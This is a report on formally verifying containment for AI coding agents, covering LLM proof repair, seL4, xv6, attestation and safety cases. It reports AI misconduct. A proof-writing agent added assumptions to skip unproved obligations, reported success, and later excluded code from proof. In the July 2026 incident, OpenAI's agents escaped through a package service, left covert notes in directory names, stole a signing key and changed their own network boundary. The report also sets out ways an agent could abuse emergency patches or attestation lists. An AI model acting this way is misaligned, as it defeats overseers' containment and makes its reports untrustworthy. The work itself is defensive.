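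In a large system, one code change can require proof updates in many places. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes the seL4 proofs as long chains of lemmas that run across many files and layers. In July 2025 the kernel's developers added one new kind of capability, and the log of seL4's proof repository shows related updates in at least five proof directories, including those for access control and confidentiality. According to an abstract from the seL4 Summit (2025), the proofs once depended so closely on constants such as memory addresses that even simple configuration changes needed a verification expert. At that time the proofs covered 5 of the 29 platforms on which seL4 ran.

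### How a prover searches for a missing proof

Researchers have used seL4 to test whether language models can take over some of this work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. One of its examples is a theorem about swapping two capabilities, which states that if the kernel holds no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist) before the swap, it holds none afterwards. The human-written proof is three commands long. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove the theorem, even after several rounds of error messages, partly because they cited lemmas that don't exist.

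The system built by He and colleagues writes a proof one command at a time. At each step, Isabelle outputs a proof state, which lists what remains to be proved and which assumptions can be used.

1. A small language model reads the proof state and proposes 128 possible next commands. The researchers had trained it on 181,887 pairs of states and commands from existing seL4 proofs.
2. Isabelle tries each command. If it rejects one because the lemma doesn't exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names. If the command itself was the wrong kind, the system keeps the lemmas and tries them with a dozen common commands.
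3. Each accepted command produces a new proof state. Automated tools look for counterexamples, since a state that has one can never be proved, and for states that duplicate earlier ones. The system discards both.
4. The system ranks the remaining states by how probable the model considered the commands that led to them, averaged so that longer proofs aren't penalised. It expands up to five of the best and repeats the process.
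5. If the search runs out, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls several automated provers, tries to finish the proof from the 16 most promising states.

The discarding in step 3 saves a lot of effort. For one theorem about arithmetic overflow, the model generated 8,445 commands. About 44% led to duplicate states, and 52% of the rest led to states with counterexamples, leaving roughly 2,250 to pursue.

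### Results on seL4

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a different small model, AutoReal-Prover, to write whole proofs and compared it with an earlier system, Selene. The scores of these two systems and He and colleagues' system form a rising series.

| System | Theorems tested | What to know about the test | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
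| Selene, with GPT-4 | 340 | A selected sample of theorems with short proofs | 27.06% |
| AutoReal-Prover | 660 | The model received the lemmas that the human proof used, and had up to 256 attempts | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues | About 2,800 | Partly a random sample, partly from areas the model had not trained on | 77.6% |

The scores in the table aren't comparable, so they don't show how much each system improved on the one before. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method on their own theorems, it proved only 5.6%. AutoReal-Prover was given lemmas taken from human proofs, which somebody repairing a new proof wouldn't have because no human proof would exist yet. On a subset of 105 theorems, it proved 54% with those lemmas and 23% without them. It also did much worse on the theorems that link seL4's specification to its C code, proving 13 of 46. A kernel developer's edits would break many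 proofs of that kind.

(He and colleagues' own failure analysis lists 692 unsolved theorems, which would put their score nearer 76%.)

The larger problem is that most seL4 theorems have short proofs. The theorems that He and colleagues' system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. By their figures, the human proofs average about three lines for the theorems the system proved and 16 to 18 for those it did not prove. It proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose proofs exceed ten lines.

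He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 80% of their proof-writing effort. To get this figure, they gave the system the first part of each human proof and measured how much it needed to finish the rest. But the average gives a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line one, and nearly all of the 80% comes from theorems that the system could prove with no help. Even when given nine-tenths of the human proof, it failed to finish 14% of the theorems.

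All these tests also remove a theorem's proof and require a model to restore it. The theorem is known to be true, its definitions are settled, and people have already proved the smaller lemmas that lead up to it. The hard part of the expiring-grants example is finding the new invariant and deciding which lemmas to restate. None of the tests measures that, or whether a model can recognise that a theorem has become false.

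### A change that needs ten proofs

A score per theorem also flatters a system whose job is to finish whole changes. Suppose a change breaks ten proofs, each needs a separate repair, and the system succeeds at each with probability 0.776. If the outcomes are independent, it repairs all ten with probability

0.776¹⁰ ≈ 0.08.

If one of the ten proofs is long and has a 20% chance of success, the chance of completing the whole change falls to 2%. To complete 90% of such changes unaided, a system would need a success rate of about 99% per proof.

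Real failures are probably not independent. One missing lemma may block several repairs, so the system would more often succeed or fail at all of them together. The 8% estimate is therefore rough, and the true figure for changes of this size could be much higher. It still shows why a system that repairs the proofs of 77.6% of theorems won't necessarily repair all the proofs affected in 77.6% of changes.

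When the system fails, it delays the change. On average it would leave two or three of the ten proofs unfinished, and a person could complete those while the old version keeps running. The checker still won't accept a bad change. This makes proof repair one of the safer jobs to give an unreliable agent, as long as the agent can't alter the theorem and the company doesn't install the change before the proofs are finished.

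### Agents that manage the whole proof

The seL4 results come from small models inside fixed search procedures, so they are weak evidence of what a current coding agent can do. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 one lemma at a time and let it read the files and choose its own approach instead of following a fixed search procedure. If the prover rejected a proof, the agent received the error and tried again, up to 30 times. Software around the agent blocked any edit that left a gap in a proof or assumed the goal as an axiom, and checked that the agent had not dropped or altered the lemma.

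The agent proved everything the researchers gave it. This included all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory, and 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

This result is much stronger than the seL4 series, but most of it has the same weakness. Iris is public, so its proofs may have been in the model's training data, and people had already stated every lemma. The 72 lemmas the model proved in an unfinished Lean version of Iris are better evidence because nobody had yet translated them, although each already had a proof in the original prover.

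Agents can also produce new proofs in bulk. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, reports 78,277 lines of Isabelle in 19 working days, covering a large part of a topology textbook. These proofs did not have to keep up with changing code, but they use the same prover as seL4.

*Agentic Proof Automation* (Xu and Odersky, 2026) comes closer to everyday proof work. Agents completed 87% of 189 tasks in building a 14,000-line Lean proof about a programming language's type system. People had to step in on 16% of the tasks, and they also supplied the definitions, the theorems and the overall strategy. Xu and Odersky thought the agents fell short in creative reasoning, which is needed to come up with a new invariant.

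Two papers deal directly with proof maintenance. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes extending a verified garbage collector, which reclaims a program's unused memory. The original proof assumed that programs never update existing data to point at newer data. Removing that assumption meant changing both the model and the proofs, and an agent did much of the repair under close supervision. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), an agent fixes defects found by testing compilers that an agent wrote, then updates any proofs that the fixes break. The researchers knew of no earlier work in which automatic code repairs led to automatic proof repairs.

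Proof repair was harder earlier in the year. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) calls the process slow and often circular, because fixing one error tended to introduce another. The model had no access to the proof state as it worked. Instead, it edited a file, ran the whole checker and read the errors. During long sessions it also lost track of its progress and reread the same files.

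### A kernel with proofs by agents

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), from MIT, is the best evidence so far that agents can prove a whole kernel correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that people wrote for teaching, without planning to verify it. The proof of its 6,657 lines of C and assembly is about 1.6 million lines long and took 102 days, including the time to build the method. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

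The proof covers several things that the seL4 proofs assume or exclude. It applies to the compiled binary, so the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base. It includes the boot code, several processor cores running at once, and a disk controller that writes directly to memory. The theorem also implies that an unknown program run under xv6's "seccomp" command, a simple sandbox, cannot change any file except through files that were already open when it started.

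It does not show that the program keeps secrets. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved that one process cannot pass data to another, so their theorem limits what a program can damage but not what it can leak. They have also not proved that the kernel always makes progress. And the theorem depends on their model of the hardware, part of which they wrote themselves. (They found a bug in the part they took from the official RISC-V description.)

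The project offers less evidence about maintenance. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved the whole development from one prover, Rocq, to another, Lean, which suggests that even a proof of this size can be reworked after it is written. But moving a proof to another prover is a different task from repairing it after the code changes. The kernel they verified is the existing one, apart from bug fixes and a few other small changes, so the agent has not had to update the proof through years of new features.

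The people directing the agent had designed the method, and their prompts came to about three times the length of the paper, so another company's engineers might need longer than 102 days. The proof also has about 240 lines for each line of kernel code, against roughly 23 in seL4's first proof, and nobody knows how well a proof of that size can be maintained through hundreds of changes. Still, the result is strong evidence that agents can do more than re-prove easy lemmas.

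### Security software in Ada/SPARK

Tobias Philipp of secunet, a German security company, had agents write the code as well as the proofs. The collection in *The Prover Is the Judge* has 77,700 lines and includes cryptographic routines, secure network protocols and a chat client. The prover proved 49,280 proof obligations, which are logical statements it generates from the code and its annotations. A person wrote one component, a hash map that accounts for 1,800 of the lines and 5,039 of the obligations.

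SPARK, the language Philipp used, suits changing code better than Isabelle does. After an edit, the tool regenerates the proof obligations and automated solvers try to prove them from scratch, so there is seldom a proof script to break. The agent mainly has to keep the annotations correct. The solvers failed on only a few obligations, such as a fact about rearranging an 8×8 block of bits, and the agent proved those in Isabelle.

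In exchange, most of the theorems are weaker. The proofs show that the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange routine compute the right answer. For the network protocols and the newer cryptography, they mostly show that the code never overflows, reads outside an array or uses a value before setting it.

Philipp estimates that the agents cut supervision time by a factor of 20 to 40, based on one comparison that Philipp calls illustrative only. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to implement the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, while a comparable implementation by the agents took about six hours of supervision. That gives a factor of 40, or about 20 after counting review and the time spent preparing the agent's instructions. Three of the projects together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

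Some defects passed every proof:

- In FrodoKEM, the agent always encoded two bits per number. This is right for the smallest version of the scheme and wrong for the larger ones. Published test answers for the larger versions exposed it.
- In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, the agent swapped two of the inputs used to derive each key. The connection seemed to open normally, and failed at the first encrypted packet when Philipp tested it against OpenSSH.

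Neither defect violated a written specification. The same could happen in a sandbox, where someone could prove that the address check never crashes even though it compares the wrong address.

The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some obligations in an early project, it added statements that made the prover assume them, and reported success. Philipp noticed and banned this. The agent later excluded pieces of code from proof. Philipp couldn't simply forbid that, because SPARK allows exclusions for good reasons, such as when code interacts with the operating system, and instead relied on written instructions and human review. An operator who lets agents maintain proofs would need to watch how much code is excluded as closely as the theorems.

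*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the team behind F*, a language for writing programs and proofs together, reports similar success at a larger scale. It says agents wrote a verified garbage collector that can replace OCaml's and a verified version of the protocol that secures web connections, each with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. The team warns that people still have to check that the agents proved what people intended, and that agents can easily produce more than anyone can review.

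### Changes that alter the specification

If a change only makes the monitor faster, the old theorem still states the property the operator wants, and the agent has to prove it again for the new code. Somebody has to write a new specification if the change affects what the monitor should enforce, such as making grants expire.

Agents are noticeably worse at writing specifications than at verifying code against one they are given. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) built formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests in Python projects and used them to test Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the patches that passed every test were still wrong on some input. When the agent received a correct specification and had to verify its patch against it, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85% to 95%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better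 than with no specification. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit, and the rest usually left out part of the required behaviour.

A specification can easily omit a necessary condition. In one of the issues, a plotting library was cutting off parts of a graph. The correct specification requires the frame to contain every point and touch the outermost point on each side. An agent that wrote only the first requirement could satisfy it with an enormous frame. For a monitor, the equivalent mistake would be to specify that expired grants must fail but omit that revoked grants must still fail.

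These were everyday Python issues with vague descriptions, and the audit relied on other models to find faults. People who maintain a kernel would describe a change more carefully. But the result suggests that agents should write the code and proofs, while people write, or at least closely read, each change to the specification. Those changes should be much rarer and shorter than changes to the code.

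### Emergency patches

Sometimes a company can't wait for an updated proof before it deploys a fix. Suppose someone reports that programs can misuse an operation that the specification allows, and the fix adds a check to the verified kernel. The company then has to choose between the old kernel, which has a proof and a known flaw, and the fixed kernel, which has no proof yet.

It is tempting to say that the new kernel is still mostly proved, but for a kernel that means very little. All of its code runs with full hardware privilege, so a single unproved function could write anywhere in memory, and the integrity theorem would no longer hold for any of it. (A fix to code that was never proved, such as seL4's boot code, raises no such problem, because the company loses nothing by installing it.)

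Invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance per day of exploiting the known flaw, and the unproved fix has a 5% chance of containing a serious new one. If the new flaw is accidental, assume attackers exploit it as quickly as the known one, which is pessimistic because nobody has announced it. If the fix's author planted it, assume the author exploits it at once.

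| Time until the proof is ready | Risk from keeping the known flaw | Risk from the fix, if its flaw would be accidental | Risk from the fix, if its flaw would be planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 9.6% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Six hours | 0.5% | 0.03% | 5% |

If the company is worried only about honest mistakes, it should install the fix immediately. If it suspects the author, it should wait for the proof if that takes six hours, but install the unproved fix if the proof would take five days. So faster proof repair would help most against the kind of author that people who hold the first view worry about.

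Until the new code has a proof, it matters again who wrote it. The company should therefore have a person write, or at least read, the emergency fix, which is usually short. It could also postpone the choice by switching off the vulnerable operation or pausing the agents that can reach it.

An emergency route also gives agents a way around the checker. An agent could get unproved code into service by reporting an urgent flaw, or by creating one. The company can limit this by letting only people declare an emergency, and by automatically restoring the old version, with the vulnerable operation switched off, if the proof isn't finished by a fixed deadline.

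### A test over months of changes

None of these studies followed a verified system through a long period of ordinary development. A direct test would take a kernel that already has complete proofs, such as seL4 or xv6, and let agents make every change to it for six months. Changes would be merged only after all the proofs passed. Agents could propose changes to the theorems and the specification, but only people could make them.

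The researchers would record how long each repair took, how often a person had to help, and how much specification text people had to read. They should also compare the last month with the first, because proofs that agents patch repeatedly may become fragile, and repairs would then take longer even if every change succeeded. If none of a hundred changes needed human help, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that agents need help with at most about 3% of similar changes.

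Some of the requested changes should be impossible, such as a feature that would break the integrity theorem. The researchers could see whether the agent reports the conflict, keeps trying, or looks for a way to weaken the theorem or exclude code from proof. They could also announce a few emergencies without warning and measure the time from each report to the proved fix.

A cheaper version could start now. seL4's repository records how its developers changed the code and repaired the proofs. Researchers could take changes made after a model's training ended, give an agent built on that model the new code and the old proofs, and compare its repairs and working time with the developers'. This would not test how fragile proofs slowly build up, but unlike the tests on hidden proofs, it would include the work of finding new invariants and restating lemmas.

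## Whether the orchestrator, its policy and the deployment path can be proved

Even a kernel with an up-to-date proof will enforce a harmful grant. Under seL4's integrity theorem, a component can change only what the policy allows, but the theorem does not establish that the policy is right. If an orchestrator gives a coding agent write access to the payroll directory, the kernel will enforce that grant and the theorem will still hold. So an operator also has to check whether the orchestrator makes the right grants, whether the policy matches what its owner meant, and whether the machines are running the proved programs.

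### What an agent gains by taking over a service

Suppose the coding agent, A, may connect only to the package proxy, P, which may connect to the internet to fetch packages. The operator proves that A contacts only P. A then uses a flaw in P to take control of it, and can make it fetch or send anything. The theorem is still true, because every connection from A still goes to P, but A can now reach the internet through P.

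An agent that takes over a service can do whatever the service is allowed to do, which is called transitive authority. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed* (2026) makes the same point about allowlists, which are lists of the destinations a program may contact. If the program can take over one of those destinations, it can also reach everything that destination can reach.

An operator can work out the worst case. Let K be the set of components the agent controls, which at first contains only A. If anything in K can send input to a component that might have an exploitable flaw, add that component to K, and repeat until K stops growing. The agent's worst-case authority is then

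auth*(A) = the union of auth(c) over every component c in K.

This calculation is the same as the earlier one for agents that can write enforcing code, except that the agent takes over a component instead of rewriting it. In the example, K = {A, P}, so auth*(A) includes the internet.

The operator can fix this by proving that P sends nothing except download requests for packages on a fixed list, which keeps P out of K. It may be easier to cut P off from the internet and have a separate system copy packages into it beforehand. If the agent then took over P, it would gain only a store of packages.

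### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in containers without direct internet access and installed software through an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI's technical report says that from 8 July agents used a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, while trying to solve their test tasks, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

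OpenAI had assumed that agents without direct internet access would stay off the internet. It concludes in its report that this restriction was not enough when agents could exploit shared services with "transitive paths" out. The package service was part of the trusted computing base for this restriction, although it was a large third-party product that many agents could reach with the same credentials.

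Agents had already used the service to reach the internet in May and had gained administrative control of it in June. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew were vulnerable. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early the next day through a different flaw. In terms of the calculation above, the repairs had removed particular flaws, but the service was still unproved and still had a way to the internet.

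| What the agents did | Would a verified kernel have stopped it? | What else could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Left notes for one another in the package service | No, because they were allowed to write there | A separate copy of the service for each task |
| Reached the internet through the service | No, because the service could reach it | A service with no route to the internet |
| Gained root access to the virtual machine around a sandbox | Perhaps, but OpenAI doesn't explain how they did it | Outbound network controls, which did refuse a direct connection |
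| Stored their own container image under a trusted name | No | Requesting images by hash instead of by name |
| Used a published Linux flaw to take over a server on 19 July | Probably | A prompt kernel update |
| Made administrator credentials with a stolen signing key | No | A key that the service could use but not read |

The server takeover was not part of the route to Hugging Face, so a verified kernel would have prevented a serious breach inside OpenAI but probably not the attack on Hugging Face that made the incident famous.

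The case of the agent with root access to the virtual machine gives some support for using layers. The network controls, an independent layer, blocked the agent's attempt to reach the internet. It got out only through the package service, a route that the controls' policy had left open.

The notes are a modern example of Lampson's storage channels. In May, agents wrote them as files using the credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. In July, they encoded messages in directory names. A proof that the service matched its manual would not have ruled this out. The operator would have needed a specification that forbids separate tasks from exchanging information.

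This account relies mainly on OpenAI, although the company says outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, checked its key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report focuses on how the agents collaborated, so it is a weaker check on OpenAI's claims about its network.

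### Containment verification

An operator could try to prove the orchestrator as well as the kernel. Moon and Varshney (2026) do this in *Containment Verification* for PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines that receives the action a model has chosen and carries it out. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and believe it is the first such proof.

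In the Dafny proof, the model is a procedure with no body. The proof assumes only that this procedure returns a value of type "Action", so it must hold for every such value, whether the model is hostile, careless or picking actions at random.

Suppose the framework is in state s and the model issues action a. The framework emits an event e, which is either an effect on the outside world or a refusal, and moves to state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if that step is acceptable. As in the seL4 proofs, there is an abstract description, M, and an implementation, I. The theorem has two premises:

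- **Safety of the abstract description.** For every possible sequence of actions, each step of M satisfies its policy, Π_M.
- **Refinement.** M and I start in related states. Each step of I has a matching step of M, with the same action, a related event and a related end state. If the step of M satisfies Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

It follows that every step of I satisfies Π_I, whatever the model does. The proof matches the real run to the abstract run step by step, as the seL4 proof does. Both runs use the same actions, and the first premise covers every sequence of actions.

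The policy for PocketFlow lets the agent read only paths under its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the formal specification, the model of the code and the proof, starting from a trusted template. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two small applications, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each path through an application. They then compiled the verified program to Python and gave it both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. But the program keeps that record itself, so the test would not have detected any effect missing from the record.

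The guarantee also holds only if every effect the agent can have passes through the framework. Moon and Varshney call this condition "effect exclusivity", and their theorem does not establish it. If the agent can run code that opens files or network connections directly, the sandbox and the kernel have to block that access. Moon and Varshney rate their method's guarantee as "universal" and a sandbox's as only "empirical", but in such a deployment their method's guarantee would depend on the sandbox's. They recommend using both.

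The method works best when the agent has a small set of narrow actions. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general shell undermines the guarantee, but a coding agent is not much use without one. The theorem would prove only that the agent calls no tool except the approved "shell", which is as weak a guarantee as proving that it contacts only the package proxy.

The orchestrator's own operations look more promising. It starts agents, mounts directories, attaches networks and issues tokens. These operations are few and well defined, so it seems feasible to prove that each follows the policy. Moon and Varshney have not done this for a large framework, but they name LangChain, which is widely used, as a natural next step.

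### ClawLess and HAMR

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, put the limits lower down, at the system calls through which an agent uses files and networks. Their policies give different permissions to the agent, to scripts that it downloads, and to the monitor. A policy can also depend on what has already happened. For example, once the agent has read a sensitive file, it may never again send data over an outbound connection:

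Read(file) at time t ⇒ □ ¬Write(connection),

where □ means "at every later time". This is more useful than a fixed rule, because the agent can use the network until it reads something sensitive. But the rule follows the agent, not the data. The agent could copy the secret into an ordinary file, and a second agent that had never opened the original could send the copy.

A solver checks whether a proposed configuration satisfies the policies. If a developer lets the agent run a downloaded script outside the script sandbox, the solver reports a violation. Another program translates the configuration into rules for system calls, and a user-space kernel and BPF programs enforce them while the agent runs.

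Lu and colleagues describe ClawLess's policies as "formally verified", but they report no proof that the translation is correct or that the monitor enforces the result. They assume that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws, though they admit that no software or hardware is flawless. They also report no evaluation, so there is little evidence for the design yet.

HAMR, a framework for building systems on seL4, uses specifications earlier in development. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University explains in the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts that engineers draw a system's components and connections and attach a contract to each component. HAMR then generates C or Rust code from the drawing and sets up the components on seL4. Agents can now write the drawings, contracts, code, tests and proofs. People step in at set points to work on the design, specify and validate properties, and do audits.

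| | Containment verification | ClawLess | HAMR with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people or models specify | Which effects the framework may have | Which permissions each part of the system has | What each component, and the whole system, must do |
| Who writes it | Models, from a trusted template | Developers | Agents, with people specifying and validating properties |
| What tools check beforehand | That the framework obeys the policy for every action | That the configuration fits the policy | That components meet their contracts, where someone has proved this |
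| What happens at run time | The verified program refuses forbidden actions | Monitors check each system call | Monitors check component contracts and system-wide rules |

A run-time monitor is useful for properties that nobody has managed to prove, such as how several components behave together. But if it only reports a violation, the report may come too late. Restarting a component can repair a wrong setting but cannot recover a password that has already left the machine. Hatcliff's abstract mentions experiments with agents but gives no results.

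### Specifications that permit the wrong thing

All three approaches depend on someone writing the right specification. The specification "A contacts only P" leaves out what P can do, even though it is true and precise. Other specifications fail in less obvious ways.

The theorem in the PocketFlow proof, for example, requires every path that the agent reads to satisfy "StartsWith" for the workspace directory. If that means a plain text comparison and the workspace is /project, then /project/../keys and /project-old/keys both pass, although the first leads to /keys and the second is in a different directory. The paper prints only extracts of the proof, which do not define the comparison, so the full version may handle such paths. An operator would have to check, because Dafny would accept the theorem either way.

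ClawLess has a similar problem in its printed formulas. Most of its permissions, such as Read and Write, allow something, but NoExecute forbids running a file. To isolate a secure directory, ClawLess gives the agent an empty set of permissions for it. Read literally, the empty set blocks reading and writing but lets the agent run the files, because it omits NoExecute. Another ClawLess policy requires the agent to have NoExecute for everything, which contradicts the empty set. The implementation may well avoid this. A solver given both policies would find the contradiction, but one given only the first would accept the mistake.

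A specification can also be true because it restricts nothing. Moon and Varshney found this in a document-search application. The template had a field for tool calls but none for documents read. When the model writing the specification could see the application's code, it detected the mismatch and left the field empty. The property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because the application never recorded a tool call, and nothing limited which documents the agent could read.

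Moon and Varshney normally hide the code from the model at this stage so that it cannot write a specification that just describes what the code already does. With the code hidden, the model used the tool-call field for documents. The resulting rule had a misleading name, but it did limit which documents the agent could read.

They also test that each specification loads without errors and that the proof fails when a program strips out its key parts or a model inserts a plausible mistake. The empty rule passed all these tests. They propose adding a check that every list a rule restricts can contain something, which would catch the empty rule but not a missing one.

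An agent's specification therefore needs more scrutiny than its code, as the tests on Python projects also suggested.

**People would own a short policy.** For the coding agent, it might require that no file outside /project changes, that nothing leaves the machine except requests for packages on a list, and that only two named people can change these rules. Anyone at the company could read that, but the formal version needs definitions of "outside" and "request", which can be long. ClawLess, for example, has to map many Linux system calls to its permissions, including some that read one file and write another in a single step. People would have to own these definitions too, although several companies could share and check one set.

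**Tests of the policy.** The operator lists events that the policy must forbid and events that it must allow, then checks that it does both. Past incidents are a good source of these events. Replaying the July escape against the policy "A contacts only P" would show that the policy is incomplete, because it would allow the connections that let the agents out.

In **independent restatement**, two people each turn the same English sentence into formal rules without consulting each other. A solver then looks for an event that one version allows and the other forbids. If one person compared the text of paths and the other worked out where each path really leads, the solver could return /project/../keys. The method would miss a mistake that both people made, as Knight and Leveson's programmers often did. It is unknown how many errors it would find in real confinement policies.

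These replies work well together because each can catch errors that another misses, but none can show that the policy covers a danger nobody has thought of.

### From a proved program to a running one

A proof applies to a particular program, and the operator still has to get that program onto the machine. Reproducible builds and separation of duties help ensure that the signed binary came from the approved source.

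With secure boot, the firmware checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each program checks the one after. This shows that someone with the signing key approved the software, but not that it is the proved version.

Attestation can show which version it is. As the machine starts, it calculates the hash of each program it loads and adds it to a running record:

new record = H(old record, hash of the program),

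where H is a cryptographic hash function. If any program is different, missing or out of order, the final record changes. A separate computer, the verifier, sends a random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the record. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. The verifier then compares the record with the value expected for the proved software.

Suppose a maintaining agent has the right to deploy software to the coding agent's server, and it wants a sandbox that doesn't check addresses.

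| What the agent could do | What would expose or stop it | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Install an unsigned build | Secure boot | The agent can switch secure boot off |
| Sign an altered build with a stolen key | Attestation, because the hash is wrong | The agent can edit the list of approved hashes |
| Reinstall an old, signed version with a known flaw | Attestation, because the hash is out of date | Nobody has removed the old hash from the list |
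| Keep the proved programs but loosen the policy file | Attestation, if the record includes the policy | The orchestrator loads its policy after the record is complete |
| Move the coding agent to a server without the sandbox | A credential store that serves only attested machines | The coding agent already has a token that works anywhere |

The verifier, the list of hashes and the credential store therefore belong in the core that only people may change, because attestation adds nothing if the maintaining agent can edit all three.

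Attestation also shows only what a machine loaded, not what happened to it afterwards. Agents took over OpenAI's package service, which was approved software, while it was running, so attestation at startup would have found nothing wrong. An operator needs both a proof, which can rule out some takeovers of this kind, and attestation, which can show that the proved program is the one in use.

The July incident also shows how a trusted signature or name can mislead. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material the earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to gain administrator access again. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep any malicious software on the service. Removing such software would therefore not have been enough without replacing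 the key. Special hardware can sign credentials without revealing the key, but an intruder could still request signatures while in control.

Agents also got the service to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran it. A machine that requests an image by hash can reject a substitute even if it has the trusted image's name.

On 19 July agents gained access to tokens for the systems that manage OpenAI's secrets, identities and automated builds in this environment. They used credentials they had obtained to create public entry points to part of OpenAI's internal network. The agents could therefore change the boundary meant to contain them, which is the risk raised in the first view. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

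Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. OpenAI warns in its incident report that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. An operator should therefore recalculate auth*(A) after every configuration change, and could automate this.

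Attestation for seL4 is at an early stage. In the summit abstracts, Alexander Weidinger of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC describes running seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. His team has replaced the usual startup software with a much smaller program and is adding initial support for remote attestation. This could eventually let a customer confirm that the right kernel was running, but that kernel would lack the security theorems because AMD's server processors are x86.

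Updates are less of a problem if the critical part rarely changes. Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes industrial control systems, describes a design on seL4 that lets engineers update less critical software without disturbing the isolation or timing of certified functions. A similar division would let agents update a coding agent's tools often while people approved the few changes to its sandbox.

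Much of the deployment path could be proved, including the programs that check signatures, compare hashes and install updates. But a proof cannot show that the company has listed everyone who holds a key, or that an administrator has not lent one to an agent.

### What OpenAI asks of containment

A company that relies on all these pieces needs a way to combine the evidence for them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

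OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

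According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines tell developers to repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and network perimeter, using versions of the models they are training, and to close any gaps. Developers should also attack every service a model could touch during training, which would include a package service like the one that failed in July. They should keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can edit afterwards. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, so they would not apply to a coding agent in use at a company.

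IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each case and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

The request to test every reachable service directly addresses the assumption that failed. But unsuccessful attacks are weak evidence of security, especially if the attacking models did not use their full capabilities.

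OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the company's attacking agents have found weaknesses including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. The company has put network barriers around the whole cluster, outside the sandboxes and virtual machines, and says that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone.

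A safety case could combine such tests with proofs. To support the claim that no agent in a training run can reach the internet, a company might argue as follows:

1. The calculation of auth*(A) finds no route to the internet, even if the agents take over every unproved service they can reach.
2. A proof shows that the kernel and orchestrator enforce the policy used in that calculation. The case lists the proof's assumptions.
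3. Attestation shows that every machine loaded the proved programs and that policy.
4. People outside the team have attacked the assumptions in step 2, and the case reports what they found.
5. No agent can change the policy, the list of approved hashes or the case's evidence.

A reviewer could then see which step a newly discovered flaw affects. The PwnEscape flaw, for example, would have undermined step 2 for a company that relied on Linux to separate its virtual machines.

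### A trial of the whole chain

Researchers have tested parts of this chain separately, but it is still unknown whether they work together. A trial could start with a small orchestrator that only starts an agent, mounts a directory, attaches a network, issues a token and stops the agent. The researchers would prove that the orchestrator follows a policy written by people, run it on a verified kernel, and use attestation to control which machines receive credentials.

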